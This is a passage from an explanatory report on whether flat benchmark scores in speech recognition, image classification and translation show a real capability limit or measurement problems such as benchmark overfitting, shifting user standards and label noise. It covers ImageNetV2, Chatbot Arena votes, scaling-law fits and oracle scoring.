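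The difficulty of the new images depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose them. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each candidate image showed its category, and the share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. The researchers intended ImageNetV2 to match the selection frequencies of the original images. They also drew two other correctly labelled sets from the same candidates, favouring images that more workers had accepted. Compared with the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and 2.1 points higher on the images with the highest selection frequencies.

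*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was biased. With about ten workers per image, some ambiguous images get a high selection frequency by luck. The new candidates included many ambiguous images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered most of them out of the original test. A new image was therefore less clear, on average, than an old one with the same measured frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins seem to always land heads, but they would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

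When 40 workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this difference left 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. After the correction, each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.01 (±0.09) points on the new ones. The corrected results are still evidence against severe overfitting, but they no longer show that newer classifiers gained more on the new images, and slight overfitting remains possible.

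Images with several valid labels may also explain part of the drop. Anzaku and colleagues found several valid labels on about 48% of the new images and 16% of the old ones. For their 315 classifiers, counting any valid label as correct reduced the drop from 6–14 points to 0–11 points. But the two sets of labels came from different annotation projects, and annotators may have accepted labels more readily for the new images. An earlier study that checked 1,000 images from each test found several valid labels on 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the old ones, a much smaller difference.

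The classifiers probably still have some real weakness. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) found that people were equally accurate on the original and new images, while every classifier did worse on the new ones.

The ImageNetV2 replication supports the conclusion that classifiers made real progress on ImageNet up to 2019, but an accuracy of 83% was specific to one selection of images. Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy on new images by about the same amount. ImageNetV2 also can't be used to detect learned labelling conventions, because Recht and colleagues repeated the original labelling procedure. A classifier that has learned which of several objects in an image ImageNet tends to label would keep much of that advantage on ImageNetV2.

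### How to check for benchmark optimization

These checks need an old system and a new one, since the question is whether the gain between them is real.

1. **Look for the test in the training data.** Developers' documentation sometimes lists it. With a language model, let the model write past its answer and compare the output with other test items. Finding nothing doesn't prove that there was no leak. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out leaks on the Open ASR Leaderboard, and they compare each system's results across datasets to spot a suspiciously good one.

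2. **Collect fresh items in the same way.** Use material that appeared after both systems finished training. Have annotators judge old and new items mixed together, and use one group to select items and another to measure how hard they are, which avoids the bias in ImageNetV2. Then compare the gains. If the WER fell from 8% to 6% on the old test but only from 9% to 8.5% on the fresh one, three-quarters of the gain did not carry over.

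3. **Use private data from several sources.** Private tests can saturate too, but developers can't train on them if the items stay secret. Publish few scores, because developers can still select versions of a system by submitting them repeatedly.

4. **Count copied reference errors.** Compile a list of mistakes in the references, preferably with human annotators, and check how many each system reproduces. With 1,113 errors and a copying rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 2 points; with 100 errors it is about 8. Then rescore both systems against corrected references.

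In May 2026, Hugging Face added about 30 hours of unpublished English recordings from two data vendors, Appen and DataoceanAI, to the Open ASR Leaderboard. The leaderboard shows only averages over several sets, so that developers can't tune their systems to one vendor or accent, and it leaves the private data out of the default ranking.

Appen (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 led on the public tests with an average WER of 5.33%. When the private data was included, Zoom's Scribe rose from fourth place to first and Granite fell to second. On the private data alone, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B led with 8.46%, followed by AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro with 8.81%. In March, Qwen3-ASR had ranked sixth on the public tests and Universal-3 Pro had been outside the top ten.

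Appen concludes that some public scores overstate how well models handle new speech. That fits the Hume study, in which Granite copied many errors and a smaller version of Qwen3-ASR copied few. But the private recordings also contain different accents and more conversation, so a model could move up because it handles those better. Hugging Face asked the vendors not to give these recordings to their customers but concedes that training on similar data could still help.

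No single check covers all three kinds of benchmark optimization, so the results are most informative in combination:

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Both systems do worse on fresh items, but the new one keeps its lead | The fresh items are harder, and leaks or repeated selection do not explain the gain |
| The new system loses most of its lead on fresh items | Much of the gain was specific to the old items or recordings |
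| The new system keeps its lead on fresh items but loses it on private data from other sources | It has learned the benchmark's conventions, or it is weaker on other kinds of input |
| The new system copies more reference errors than the old one | Learned conventions produced part of the gain, and corrected references will show how much |
| The new system leads on fresh items, private data and corrected references | The improvement is very likely real |
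| The score rises on the old test but stays flat on fresh items and corrected references | Benchmark optimization is probably hiding a capability plateau, if the new tests are large enough to detect a gain |

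## When users' expectations change

Users can fail to notice a real improvement, and they can also benefit greatly in a year when the score barely changes. This mismatch has three likely causes. Users may judge the system by a higher standard than before. They may give it harder work, such as dictating contracts instead of shopping lists. The score may also average together errors that differ greatly in importance.

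### From word errors to usable sentences

Someone who dictates a message can send it unedited only if every word is right. If a system gets each word wrong independently with probability w and adds no extra words, a sentence of n words is fully correct with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. For a 20-word sentence, that is 36% at a WER of 5%, 60% at 2.5% and 82% at 1%, so cutting WER from 5% to 1% more than doubles the share of sentences that need no editing.

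In practice, errors cluster. When a name is misheard, the words next to it are often wrong too, so the same number of errors affects fewer sentences. The table shows what happens if errors come in blocks of two or four words.

| WER | Independent errors | Blocks of two | Blocks of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 77% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 1% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

When word errors cluster, a given word error rate (WER) does less harm, but lowering it also helps less. Cutting WER from 5% to 1% raises the share of 20-word utterances transcribed without error by 46 percentage points if errors are independent, but by only 18 if they come in blocks of four.

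Errors also cluster by recording. Suppose 90% of sentences come from quiet rooms, with a WER of 1%, and 10% from noisy streets, with a WER of 41%. The average WER is 5%, and 74% of sentences are fully correct. If developers cut the WER on noisy streets to 16%, the average halves to 2.5%, but the share of correct sentences stays at 74%, because almost no sentence is fully correct at a 16% WER. If they cut the WER in quiet rooms to 0.1%, the average falls only to 4.2%, but 88% of sentences are now correct. The second change helps dictation more, but it would look close to a plateau on a chart of WER.

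### Exact names, codes and commands

Some words in a transcript matter much more than others. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) measures whether transcripts preserve the exact values that other software needs, such as account numbers, file paths and doses. Its 300 recordings, which the Open ASR Leaderboard added in December, contain 1,482 of these values. An AI model checks whether each value can be recovered from the transcript. It ignores harmless formatting differences but marks "500 micrograms" as wrong when the correct value is 500 mg.

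The table shows five of the 19 systems tested. OpenAI's transcribed the speech as it arrived, and the others received complete files.

| System | WER | Recordings with every value right | Values recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 4.3% | 50.3% | 84.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.8% | 54.3% | 87.6% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | 5.9% | 68.7% | 91.8% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 8.2% | 68.7% | 90.9% |
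| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 9.3% | 37.3% | 78.6% |

Deepgram's system makes nearly twice as many word errors as AssemblyAI's, but its users would have to repair only 31% of the recordings, compared with 50% for AssemblyAI's users. Across all 19 systems, the rank correlation between word error rate (WER) and the share of values recovered was −0.28, where −1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly. This figure is not very stable, since an earlier version of the study found −0.73 for 12 systems when WER was calculated without counting both the spoken and the written form of each value as correct.

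In these results, the best system's errors show little sign of clustering in particular recordings. It got every value right in 68.7% of recordings, close to the figure of about 66% expected if its errors were independent. Clustering looks stronger for all 19 systems together. In recordings with seven or eight values, they recovered 84.8% of the values. If errors were independent, 30% of those recordings would be fully correct, but 41% were. Part of that gap arises because the average mixes good and bad systems.

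How useful the systems are depends on the work. On average, they got every value right in 81% of the healthcare recordings but only 27% of the technical ones, which are full of commands and web addresses. Someone who switched from healthcare to technical dictation could easily conclude that speech recognition had got worse. The recordings are scripted, though, and their designers chose the mix of values, so these rates don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

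### Errors that survive correction

Many applications now pass the transcript to a language model, which can correct some errors before the user sees them. In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) used two language models from 2024 to correct the output of seven speech recognizers. On parliamentary speeches, GPT-4o-mini lowered the WER of the smallest Whisper model from 44.1% to 21.5%, but lowered that of the largest only from 19.0% to 18.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from 25 points to 3. On audiobooks, correction raised the lowest WER from 2.8% to 4.3%, because the language model changed words that were already right.

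The researchers also tested whether the remaining errors affected meaning. One language model wrote questions about each reference transcript, and another answered them twice, once from the reference and once from the recognizer's uncorrected output. A third model counted how often the answers differed in meaning.

| Recordings | WER, smallest to largest Whisper | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
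| Read sentences | 14.8% to 5.6% | 24.8% to 14.8% |
| Audiobooks | 8.7% to 4.4% | 30.1% to 25.4% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 44.1% to 19.0% | 47.2% to 43.5% |

On the speeches, the larger model made less than half as many word errors, but the share of differing answers fell by only 8%. Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that recognizers of all sizes get rare words wrong and that language models often can't restore them. However, the study has no control in which the language model answers twice from the same correct text. Some answers would probably differ even with a perfect transcript, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The models are also old, so the results show a possible effect but not its current size.

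### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Psychology gives some reason to expect users' standards to rise. According to Richard Oliver's expectation-confirmation theory (1980), satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what the customer expected. Research in this tradition usually tracks people's expectations of the product they are using. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) asked whether people also judge an unchanged product more harshly as its competitors improve.

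The study uses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a request and see answers from two anonymous AI models. Visitors can choose the better answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, and all are on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. They could still tell which answer was better but accepted fewer as good enough.

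A change in who votes doesn't explain the rise. Among voters active for at least a month, the same person's verdicts on the same pair became harsher over time. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, even on their first recorded vote. (The study identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.)

A more serious alternative explanation is that requests became harder. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, length, topic and several labels of difficulty, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy requests in English, it was 1.30. This is good evidence that harder requests were not the main cause, but the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes for a given pair. The log doesn't contain the requests themselves, so they may have become harder in ways the labels don't capture.

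Users' rising standards hid a great deal of progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 20.6% in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023, so someone who followed only that share would have seen a plateau.

The study can't establish why people became harsher. They may have wanted better answers, or they may have become more skilled at finding flaws in the same answers. The voters in the study also chose to spend time comparing AI models, so other users' standards may have changed more slowly.

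Complaints alone don't show whether a system or its users have changed. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) collected Reddit reactions to new chatbot releases, including complaints that the chatbots had lost their depth and creativity. In those cases the models had changed, so the users may have been right.

### Thin evidence for speech and translation

Evidence this direct is hard to find for translation and speech recognition. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Reiter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 79,286 social media posts about machine translation from 2019 to 2025 and found that professional translators' sentiment declined noticeably. But different people may have posted in different years. Translators also wrote about jobs and pay, so their sentiment could have declined because machine translation had improved enough to threaten their income.

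AI developers tended to use "quality" to mean a model's performance, while translators cared about nuance and style. The two groups could therefore disagree about progress even if neither had changed its standard.

In experiments, listeners have given unchanged speech synthesis systems lower ratings than before, but rising expectations may not be the cause. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) revisited systems from a 2013 contest, and older systems lost a full point when rated next to modern ones. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* describes follow-up experiments by the same researchers, in which ratings depended on the quality of the other systems in the test. The old systems may therefore have lost points because they were rated alongside better ones, even if listeners' lasting standards were the same. On Chatbot Arena,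 by contrast, voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their standards changed more slowly.

### Can one failure break trust?

The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar and colleagues, suggests another reason why the public still considers machine translation unreliable. One critical failure may be enough to break a user's trust. If so, trust would depend on rare failures that hardly affect an average score. Suppose a system makes a critical error in one text out of 1,000. Someone who translates 1,000 texts has a 63% chance of encountering at least one. If developers reduce the rate to one in 10,000, that chance falls to 10%, but the share of texts without a critical error rises by only 0.09 percentage points.

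The experiment that Zouhar and colleagues cite gives this idea limited support. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right. Each participant saw 60 answers with the system's stated confidence. After ten normal answers, some saw a run of wrong answers with high stated confidence.

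Five such answers lowered the average bet by 1.4 cents, and near the end of the game bets were still lower than in the control group. Three lowered it by 0.8 cents. One lowered it by 0.5 cents, which was not statistically significant. Trust declined after a few failures, but the study did not show that one was enough. A mistranslated dose or contract could do more damage than losing a few cents on a bet.

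In another version of the game, wrong answers to one type of question, such as mathematics, also lowered bets on another type, such as trivia. If translation users react the same way, a system's failures on slang could make them distrust it with business letters.

Researchers could directly test how a severe error affects trust by randomly assigning users of a translation tool to see either sound translations or the same set with one severe error. After revealing the error, they could measure how often people checked or rejected later translations. Other groups could see several minor errors or several severe ones. If one severe error has a large and lasting effect, long-time users may still distrust a system after it has improved, while new users trust it more.

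### Separating expectations from capability

The most informative design has today's users judge archived and current systems without knowing which is which. It should include requests from both periods. Here is an invented example, in which users accepted 88% of the old system's answers in 2024 but accept only 74% of the new system's answers in 2026:

| Answers | Accepted by users in 2024 | Accepted by users in 2026 |
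|---|---|---|
| Old system, requests from 2024 | 88% | 78% |
| New system, requests from 2024 | – | 84% |
| Old system, requests from 2026 | – | 60% |
| New system, requests from 2026 | – | 74% |

The top row contains the same saved answers both times, so its 10-point fall comes from stricter judgement. The new system beats the old one by 6 points on the 2024 requests and by 14 on the 2026 requests, so it has improved, especially on the newer kind of work. It also scores 10 points lower on the 2026 requests than on the 2024 ones, which means users now ask for harder things. If capability had plateaued, the old and new systems would have scored about the same on both sets of requests.

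Researchers should ask users which of two answers is better and whether each is acceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend recording both judgments because only the acceptance rate changed in their 2024 data. Neither question shows whether the remaining errors are serious. Researchers need a measure of completed work for that, such as the share of messages that people send without editing.

Comparing archived systems fairly with current ones requires giving both the same inputs. In the combined listening test by Cooper and Yamagishi, the systems within each past contest ranked in much the same order as they had originally, with correlations of at least 0.89. But the best text-to-speech system from 2016 scored lower than the best from 2013, probably because the contests had used different speakers' voices.

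Organizers can avoid some of these problems by keeping a few old systems in every evaluation. An annual speech synthesis contest did this, and by 2013 most entries were much better than the older benchmark systems, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026).

A cheaper method is to mix a fixed set of previously rated examples into each new evaluation. Suppose a set of saved translations averaged 70 points in 2024 and averages 62 in 2026. The raters have become about 8 points stricter, so a new system that scores 80 in 2026 would have scored about 88 by the 2024 standard. The set should include good, mediocre and poor examples, because raters may become stricter about some levels of quality than others.

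Chatbot Arena's unchanged models provide a test of this method. Of 18 models with many votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, averaging 1.40 points a month. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the change in standards from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change from the model's results, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. They also advise reporting the unadjusted ratings, because users' needs may have grown. Unchanged models still receive new requests, so saved answers to fixed requests are a stricter anchor.

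Anchors can also reveal differences that don't show up on an ordinary rating scale. *MuLanTTS* (2023) reports that Microsoft's synthesized speech scored 4.3 out of 5 on such a scale, almost as high as a real recording at 4.4. When listeners could compare each voice with a hidden real recording and a deliberately poor example, the synthesized speech scored 0.75 out of 1 and the real recording 0.94.

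Usage logs can show whether requests have become harder, as long as difficulty is measured the same way throughout. Chatbot Arena's operators had one AI model label all requests, old and new, by the same written criteria. For dictation, useful measures would include background noise and the number of names and codes per minute. Researchers can then compare satisfaction on requests of similar difficulty from different years. But logs contain only what users tried. If someone gives up on dictating web addresses after several failures, the logs won't show that they still want to do it, so the logged requests may be easier than the full range of what users need.

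## Recognising a real limit

If a score stays flat on a sound test, fresh test items give the same result, and the raters' standards have not changed, a capability plateau is a likely explanation. So far, though, the evidence is only that no progress is visible. The case becomes much stronger if clear errors persist after researchers correct the reference answers, several independent measures flatten at about the same time, and more training data or computing power brings little improvement.

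The measures are independent only if they could fail for different reasons. For speech recognition, a good set would be word error rate on corrected transcripts, the share of dictated messages that people send unedited, and blind comparisons of old and new systems. Two benchmarks that share a transcription convention would not be independent, because the convention could make both scores level off.

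Steady progress from extra computing power can look like a plateau. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes 20% of the remaining errors. An error rate of 30% then falls to 24%, 19.2%, 15.4% and 12.3%. The gain per step shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 3, although nothing is limiting the system. In a real plateau, each step would remove a smaller percentage of the remaining errors than the one before.

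Poor training can also make extra size look useless. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with different settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, they saw no regular improvement with size, but when they tried 256, performance improved smoothly as the models got larger.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that a change of approach can end stagnation, so even a well-documented plateau may apply only to current methods.

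### Missing information or a weak method

No system can do better if the input lacks the information needed to determine the answer. A better method could still find the answer if that information is present but current systems miss it.

A system names birds from photographs, and two of the species look identical from behind. One photograph in ten shows one of these two species from behind, and 70% of those show the more common one. The best possible guess for such a photograph is the more common species, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. Even if the system names the bird correctly in all the other photographs, its error rate is still 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%.

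This minimum is called the Bayes error. If P(k | x) is the probability that k is the right answer for input x, then

Bayes error = the average over all inputs x of (1 − the largest P(k | x)).

If a system gets 5% of the bird photographs wrong, 3 points of that error therefore come from missing information and 2 from its method. The Bayes error depends on what information the system receives. If the two species live on different continents, a system that also receives the location of each photograph could identify every bird correctly.

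Researchers seldom calculate the Bayes error for real tasks, because they would need to know how probable every possible image is in each class, as *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems* (2018) explains. But a good result on a sound test gives an upper limit on the Bayes error. If any system gets only 4% wrong, the Bayes error can't be much above 4%.

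Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve, for two-class tasks from labels that record uncertainty. If seven of ten people choose one answer and three choose the other, the item contributes 0.3, and the estimate is the average over all items. They found that the Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, may have reached, or be about to reach, this limit on benchmark datasets.

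Such an estimate measures the annotators' uncertainty, which may differ from the ambiguity in the image. If non-experts can't tell two dog breeds apart in a clear photograph, the estimate will be too high. It will be too low if there are few annotators. For an item that splits people evenly, three annotators would give an average of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because all three agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise.

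Artificial data avoid this problem. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) generated synthetic versions of standard benchmarks with known Bayes errors and trained leading classifiers on them. Some classifiers came very close to the minimum possible error. This is evidence that current methods can reach an information limit, but real photographs may be harder to learn from than synthetic ones.

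### The constant in a scaling law

Developers often describe how models improve with size by fitting a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α.

L is the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, it is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and A and α describe how quickly the loss falls. As N grows, the second term approaches zero and the loss approaches the constant E.

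For language models, researchers often interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next word that no model could remove. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains that improvement slows as models approach this floor. But if every model in the fit had the same amount of training data, E also includes the loss from limited data. Many researchers therefore add a term that shrinks as the data grow.

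A fitted E may look like a direct estimate of the limit, but data far from the floor barely determine it. The same formula can describe error rates, which makes this easy to see. Suppose developers test three models, each ten times the size of the last, and find error rates of y₁, y₂ and y₃. Each step multiplies the distance to E by the same factor, so (y₂ − E)² = (y₁ − E)(y₃ − E), which gives

E = (y₁y₃ − y₂²)/(y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂).

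Let the first two error rates be 30% and 24%. The table shows how much depends on the third.

| Error rate of the largest model | E | α | Predicted error rate for a model 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2% | 0% | 0.10 | 9.8% |
| 19.5% | 6% | 0.12 | 11.7% |
| 19.8% | 10% | 0.15 | 13.4% |

A change of 0.6 points in one measurement moves the supposed limit, E, from 0% to 10%. That change is smaller than the measurement's margin of error on a test with 10,000 items, which is about 0.8 points either way. Measurements near the floor are much more informative. Error rates of 10%, 7% and 6.25% also give an E of 6%, but changing the last one by 0.3 points moves E by only about half a point.

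The constant also includes label noise. If a share η of the labels is wrong, independently of the system's errors, the fitted floor rises from E to E + η − ηE. A task with no unavoidable error and 6% wrong labels would therefore have the same fitted floor as a task with perfect labels and a 6% unavoidable error rate. Correcting the labels and fitting the curve again can distinguish the two cases, but testing larger models can't.

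Scaling laws fitted to real training results are just as ambiguous. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of results and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest computing power in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed for the same loss. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

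Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness by fitting the law to independent samples of training runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their values of E varied widely. In a comparison of two model designs, one appeared to stay ahead if both had the same E, but to fall behind at large sizes if each had its own.

Leaving out the constant E doesn't solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results for six language models and found that doing so changed α by nearly a factor of two. A better check, which *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends, is to leave some model sizes out of the fit and see whether the curve predicts their results. A multiple-choice benchmark can also saturate while the loss is still falling, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

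### Testing whether experts can do better

A more direct way to distinguish the two kinds of limit is to give experts the items that systems get wrong. The experts should first receive exactly what the systems received, with as much time as they want. If they still fail, they should receive more context, such as the rest of the conversation or other photographs of the same animal.

| With the system's input | With more context | Likely explanation |
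|---|---|---|
| Experts succeed | Not needed | The method is the limit |
| Experts fail | Experts succeed | The system's input lacks information |
| Experts fail | Experts fail | The information may be missing, or the experts may lack the skill to use it |

The last result is the hardest to interpret because systems can surpass people. On ImageNet, classifiers identify animals much better than the best human expert did, so an expert's failure to recognise a dog breed does not show that the photograph is ambiguous.

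The right answer should come from outside the experiment where possible. A speaker can confirm what they said, and a dog's owner knows its breed. Otherwise the experts may just agree on a plausible guess. The test should also include some items that the systems got right, to show how often the experts make mistakes.

### Oracle scoring

Many systems produce several candidate answers before choosing one. Oracle scoring counts only the candidate that best matches the reference. If the oracle score is much better than the normal score, the system often produced the right answer but chose another.

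Faria and colleagues tried this on Switchboard with their corrected transcripts and the Kaldi baseline. Some candidates were whole utterances, and others were short phrases that the oracle could choose separately and join together.

| Candidates available to the oracle | WER |
|---|---|
| The system's own choice | 5.94% |
| 2 per utterance | 4.61% |
| 10 per utterance | 2.70% |
| 100 per utterance | 1.58% |
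| 1,000 per utterance | 1.09% |
| Up to 10,000 per phrase | 0.33% |
| Up to 10,000 per phrase, with 28 missing words added to the vocabulary | 0.18% |

The right words were therefore available for nearly the whole test. But the lowest figures overstate what a better method of choosing among the candidates could achieve. Half of the phrases had at least 14 candidates, so an utterance of ten such phrases has at least 14¹⁰, or about 290 billion, possible transcripts, some of which will match the reference by luck. The 28 extra words were also taken from this test because the system's vocabulary lacked them, and a developer would not normally know which words to add.

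A simple control would measure how often the oracle matches the references by luck. Researchers could replace some words in the references with others that sound similar and fit the sentence, then see how often the oracle matches those too. Faria and colleagues reported no such control. The result with ten candidates per utterance is more convincing than the 0.18%, since the oracle removes more than half of the errors with far fewer chances of a lucky match.

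A good oracle score doesn't prove that the recording contains enough information to identify the words. If a cough hides the end of a word, the candidates may include both "can" and "can't", and the oracle will be right whichever was said. IBM's research system provides better evidence that the method was the limit on Switchboard. Its WER on the same recordings was 2.30%, so the audio contained enough information to avoid most of the baseline's errors.

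A poor oracle score is also inconclusive, because the system may never have generated the right answer as a candidate. An older IBM commercial model had an oracle WER of 4.05% even with up to 1,000 candidates per utterance.

### Speech recognition before deep networks

The basic method of speech recognition changed little between the 1980s and 2010. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that systems were still improving but that the core acoustic operation had stayed essentially the same for decades. Recognisers cut the sound into short overlapping frames and used a statistical model to estimate which speech sound each frame belonged to.

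Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, had already argued that the field was stuck. In Bourlard's view, researchers had tuned the leading approach for so long that almost any new one would do worse at first, and pursuing only lower error rates suppressed innovation. One approach that Bourlard cited as an eventual success had initially raised the error rate to 130%.

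*Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010) located a major weakness of the old method. The standard model assumed that, once the current speech sound was known, each frame was independent of its neighbours. To test the effect of this assumption, the researchers sorted real frames by the part of a speech sound they represented, then built artificial utterances by drawing each frame at random from the right group. This made neighbouring frames independent, and the word error rate fell from 18% to 0.5%.

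The experiment identified a false assumption that caused many of the errors, but it doesn't show that a better model could reach 0.5% on real speech. The artificial speech was easier because its frames were independent, so each one added new evidence, while neighbouring frames in a real recording repeat much of the same information.

A year later, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) replaced the statistical model of sounds with a deep neural network. On a standard set of telephone calls, the WER fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. On four other tasks that were less like the training data, it fell by 22% to 28%. The comparison used a single recognition pass without adapting to each speaker, so it measures the benefit of the new method, not the gain over the best complete system of the time.

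### Translation before neural networks

For about a decade, the leading translation systems were phrase-based, meaning that they joined together translations of short phrases taken from large collections of human translations. Quality improved during at least part of this period. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) had people rate the best systems from 2007 and 2012 on a 100-point scale. They also had one then-current system translate both years' test texts to correct for differences in difficulty. Across seven language pairs, quality rose by an average of 10 points in five years.

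Progress was slower afterwards, at least in English-to-German translation. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives BLEU scores for successive systems on one fixed test. Syntax-based systems also use the grammatical structure of sentences, and neural systems generate the whole translation with a neural network.

| Type of system | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
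| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 |

The phrase-based systems gained 1.2 points in three years. The neural system was the worst of the three in 2015 and the best by 2.6 points a year later. All the systems came from Edinburgh except the 2015 neural one, which came from Montreal, so part of the jump reflects a different team's work. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) describe how the Edinburgh team split rare words into smaller pieces and created extra training data by machine-translating ordinary text. These and other changes improved its systems by 4.3 to 11.2 points over their own neural baselines.

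Human judges also found that neural translation had taken the lead, though not in every translation direction. At the 2016 WMT contest, they ranked Edinburgh's neural system first alone in four directions, tied for first in three and tied for second in one. From English to Russian, a system built on hand-written rules won by a wide margin.

### ImageNet before AlexNet

The ImageNet contest is weaker evidence of a plateau because it began only in 2010. The winner's top-five error rate fell by only 2.4 points in 2011, to 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet, a deep neural network, cut it to 16.4%. That year's runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of about 26%, almost the same as the 2011 winner's. The older methods had nearly stopped improving on this test, but a single year is too short to show that they had reached a limit.

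### Were there signs beforehand?

In all three tasks, people could do much better than the systems with the same input. Even before the new methods succeeded, this was good evidence that the input contained enough information for better results. In speech recognition, the 2010 experiment had also identified a specific fault in the old method.

Another sign was a rival method that was still behind but improving. Before Seide and colleagues' result, similar networks trained on only tens of hours of speech had reduced recognition errors by 16%. Early neural translation systems gave "encouraging hints" but were less accurate than phrase-based ones, according to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Perhaps the first neural system to beat a leading phrase-based one did so by only 0.5 BLEU points, in English-to-French translation. By 2015 a neural system had won a contest to translate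 TED talks from English to German by 4.7 points. In *Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Cho and Manning (2016) reported that its output needed 26% less correction than the next-best system's, and asked whether phrase-based translation was "mined out".

These signs were much better at showing that a plateau could end than when it would. Bourlard's warning came 16 years before Seide and colleagues' result. Sennrich's timeline in *NMT* traces the basic design of neural translation to a 1987 system with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words.

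The signs could also point to the wrong successor. On Sennrich's English-to-German test, syntax-based systems gained 2.6 points between 2013 and 2015, while the only neural result was well behind. Extrapolating from those results would have suggested that syntax-based translation would lead in 2016. These plateaus are also famous because they ended, while rival methods that improved for a while and then failed are easier to forget. Three successes are therefore weak evidence of how often a promising rival wins.

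### Possible limits at the end of 2026

Speech recognition, image classification and translation systems all still make errors that could reflect a real limit, but none of these possible limits meets every criterion for a plateau.

In speech recognition, the best candidates for a real limit are the speech of young children and of people with language disorders. Aphasic speech remains much harder to recognise under every transcription convention, so the reference transcripts are not the main cause of the difficulty. Trained annotators could transcribe the interviews, which suggests that the recordings contain most of the necessary information. But those results come from one date, so they can't show whether progress has stopped. For children, DrivenData's gains from new training recordings are direct evidence against a plateau. Some of the remaining errors on three- and four-year-olds may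 be due to information missing from the recordings, since a stranger can't always understand a child of that age. Asking parents to transcribe the same clips, first without and then with information about what the child was doing, would help to test this.

In image classification, the candidate for a real limit is the set of clear mistakes that remain after relabelling. EVA-02, for example, makes nearly 900 errors on images whose only valid label is the original one. Wrong labels can't easily explain these errors, but a single score can't show whether progress has stopped. The expert review in 2022 found a large difference between two leading classifiers, so progress had not stopped then. Testing each year's best classifiers on the images with a single confirmed label would show whether it has stopped since. Experts could also check whether any of EVA-02's mistakes involve photographs that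 don't show enough detail to distinguish two similar categories.

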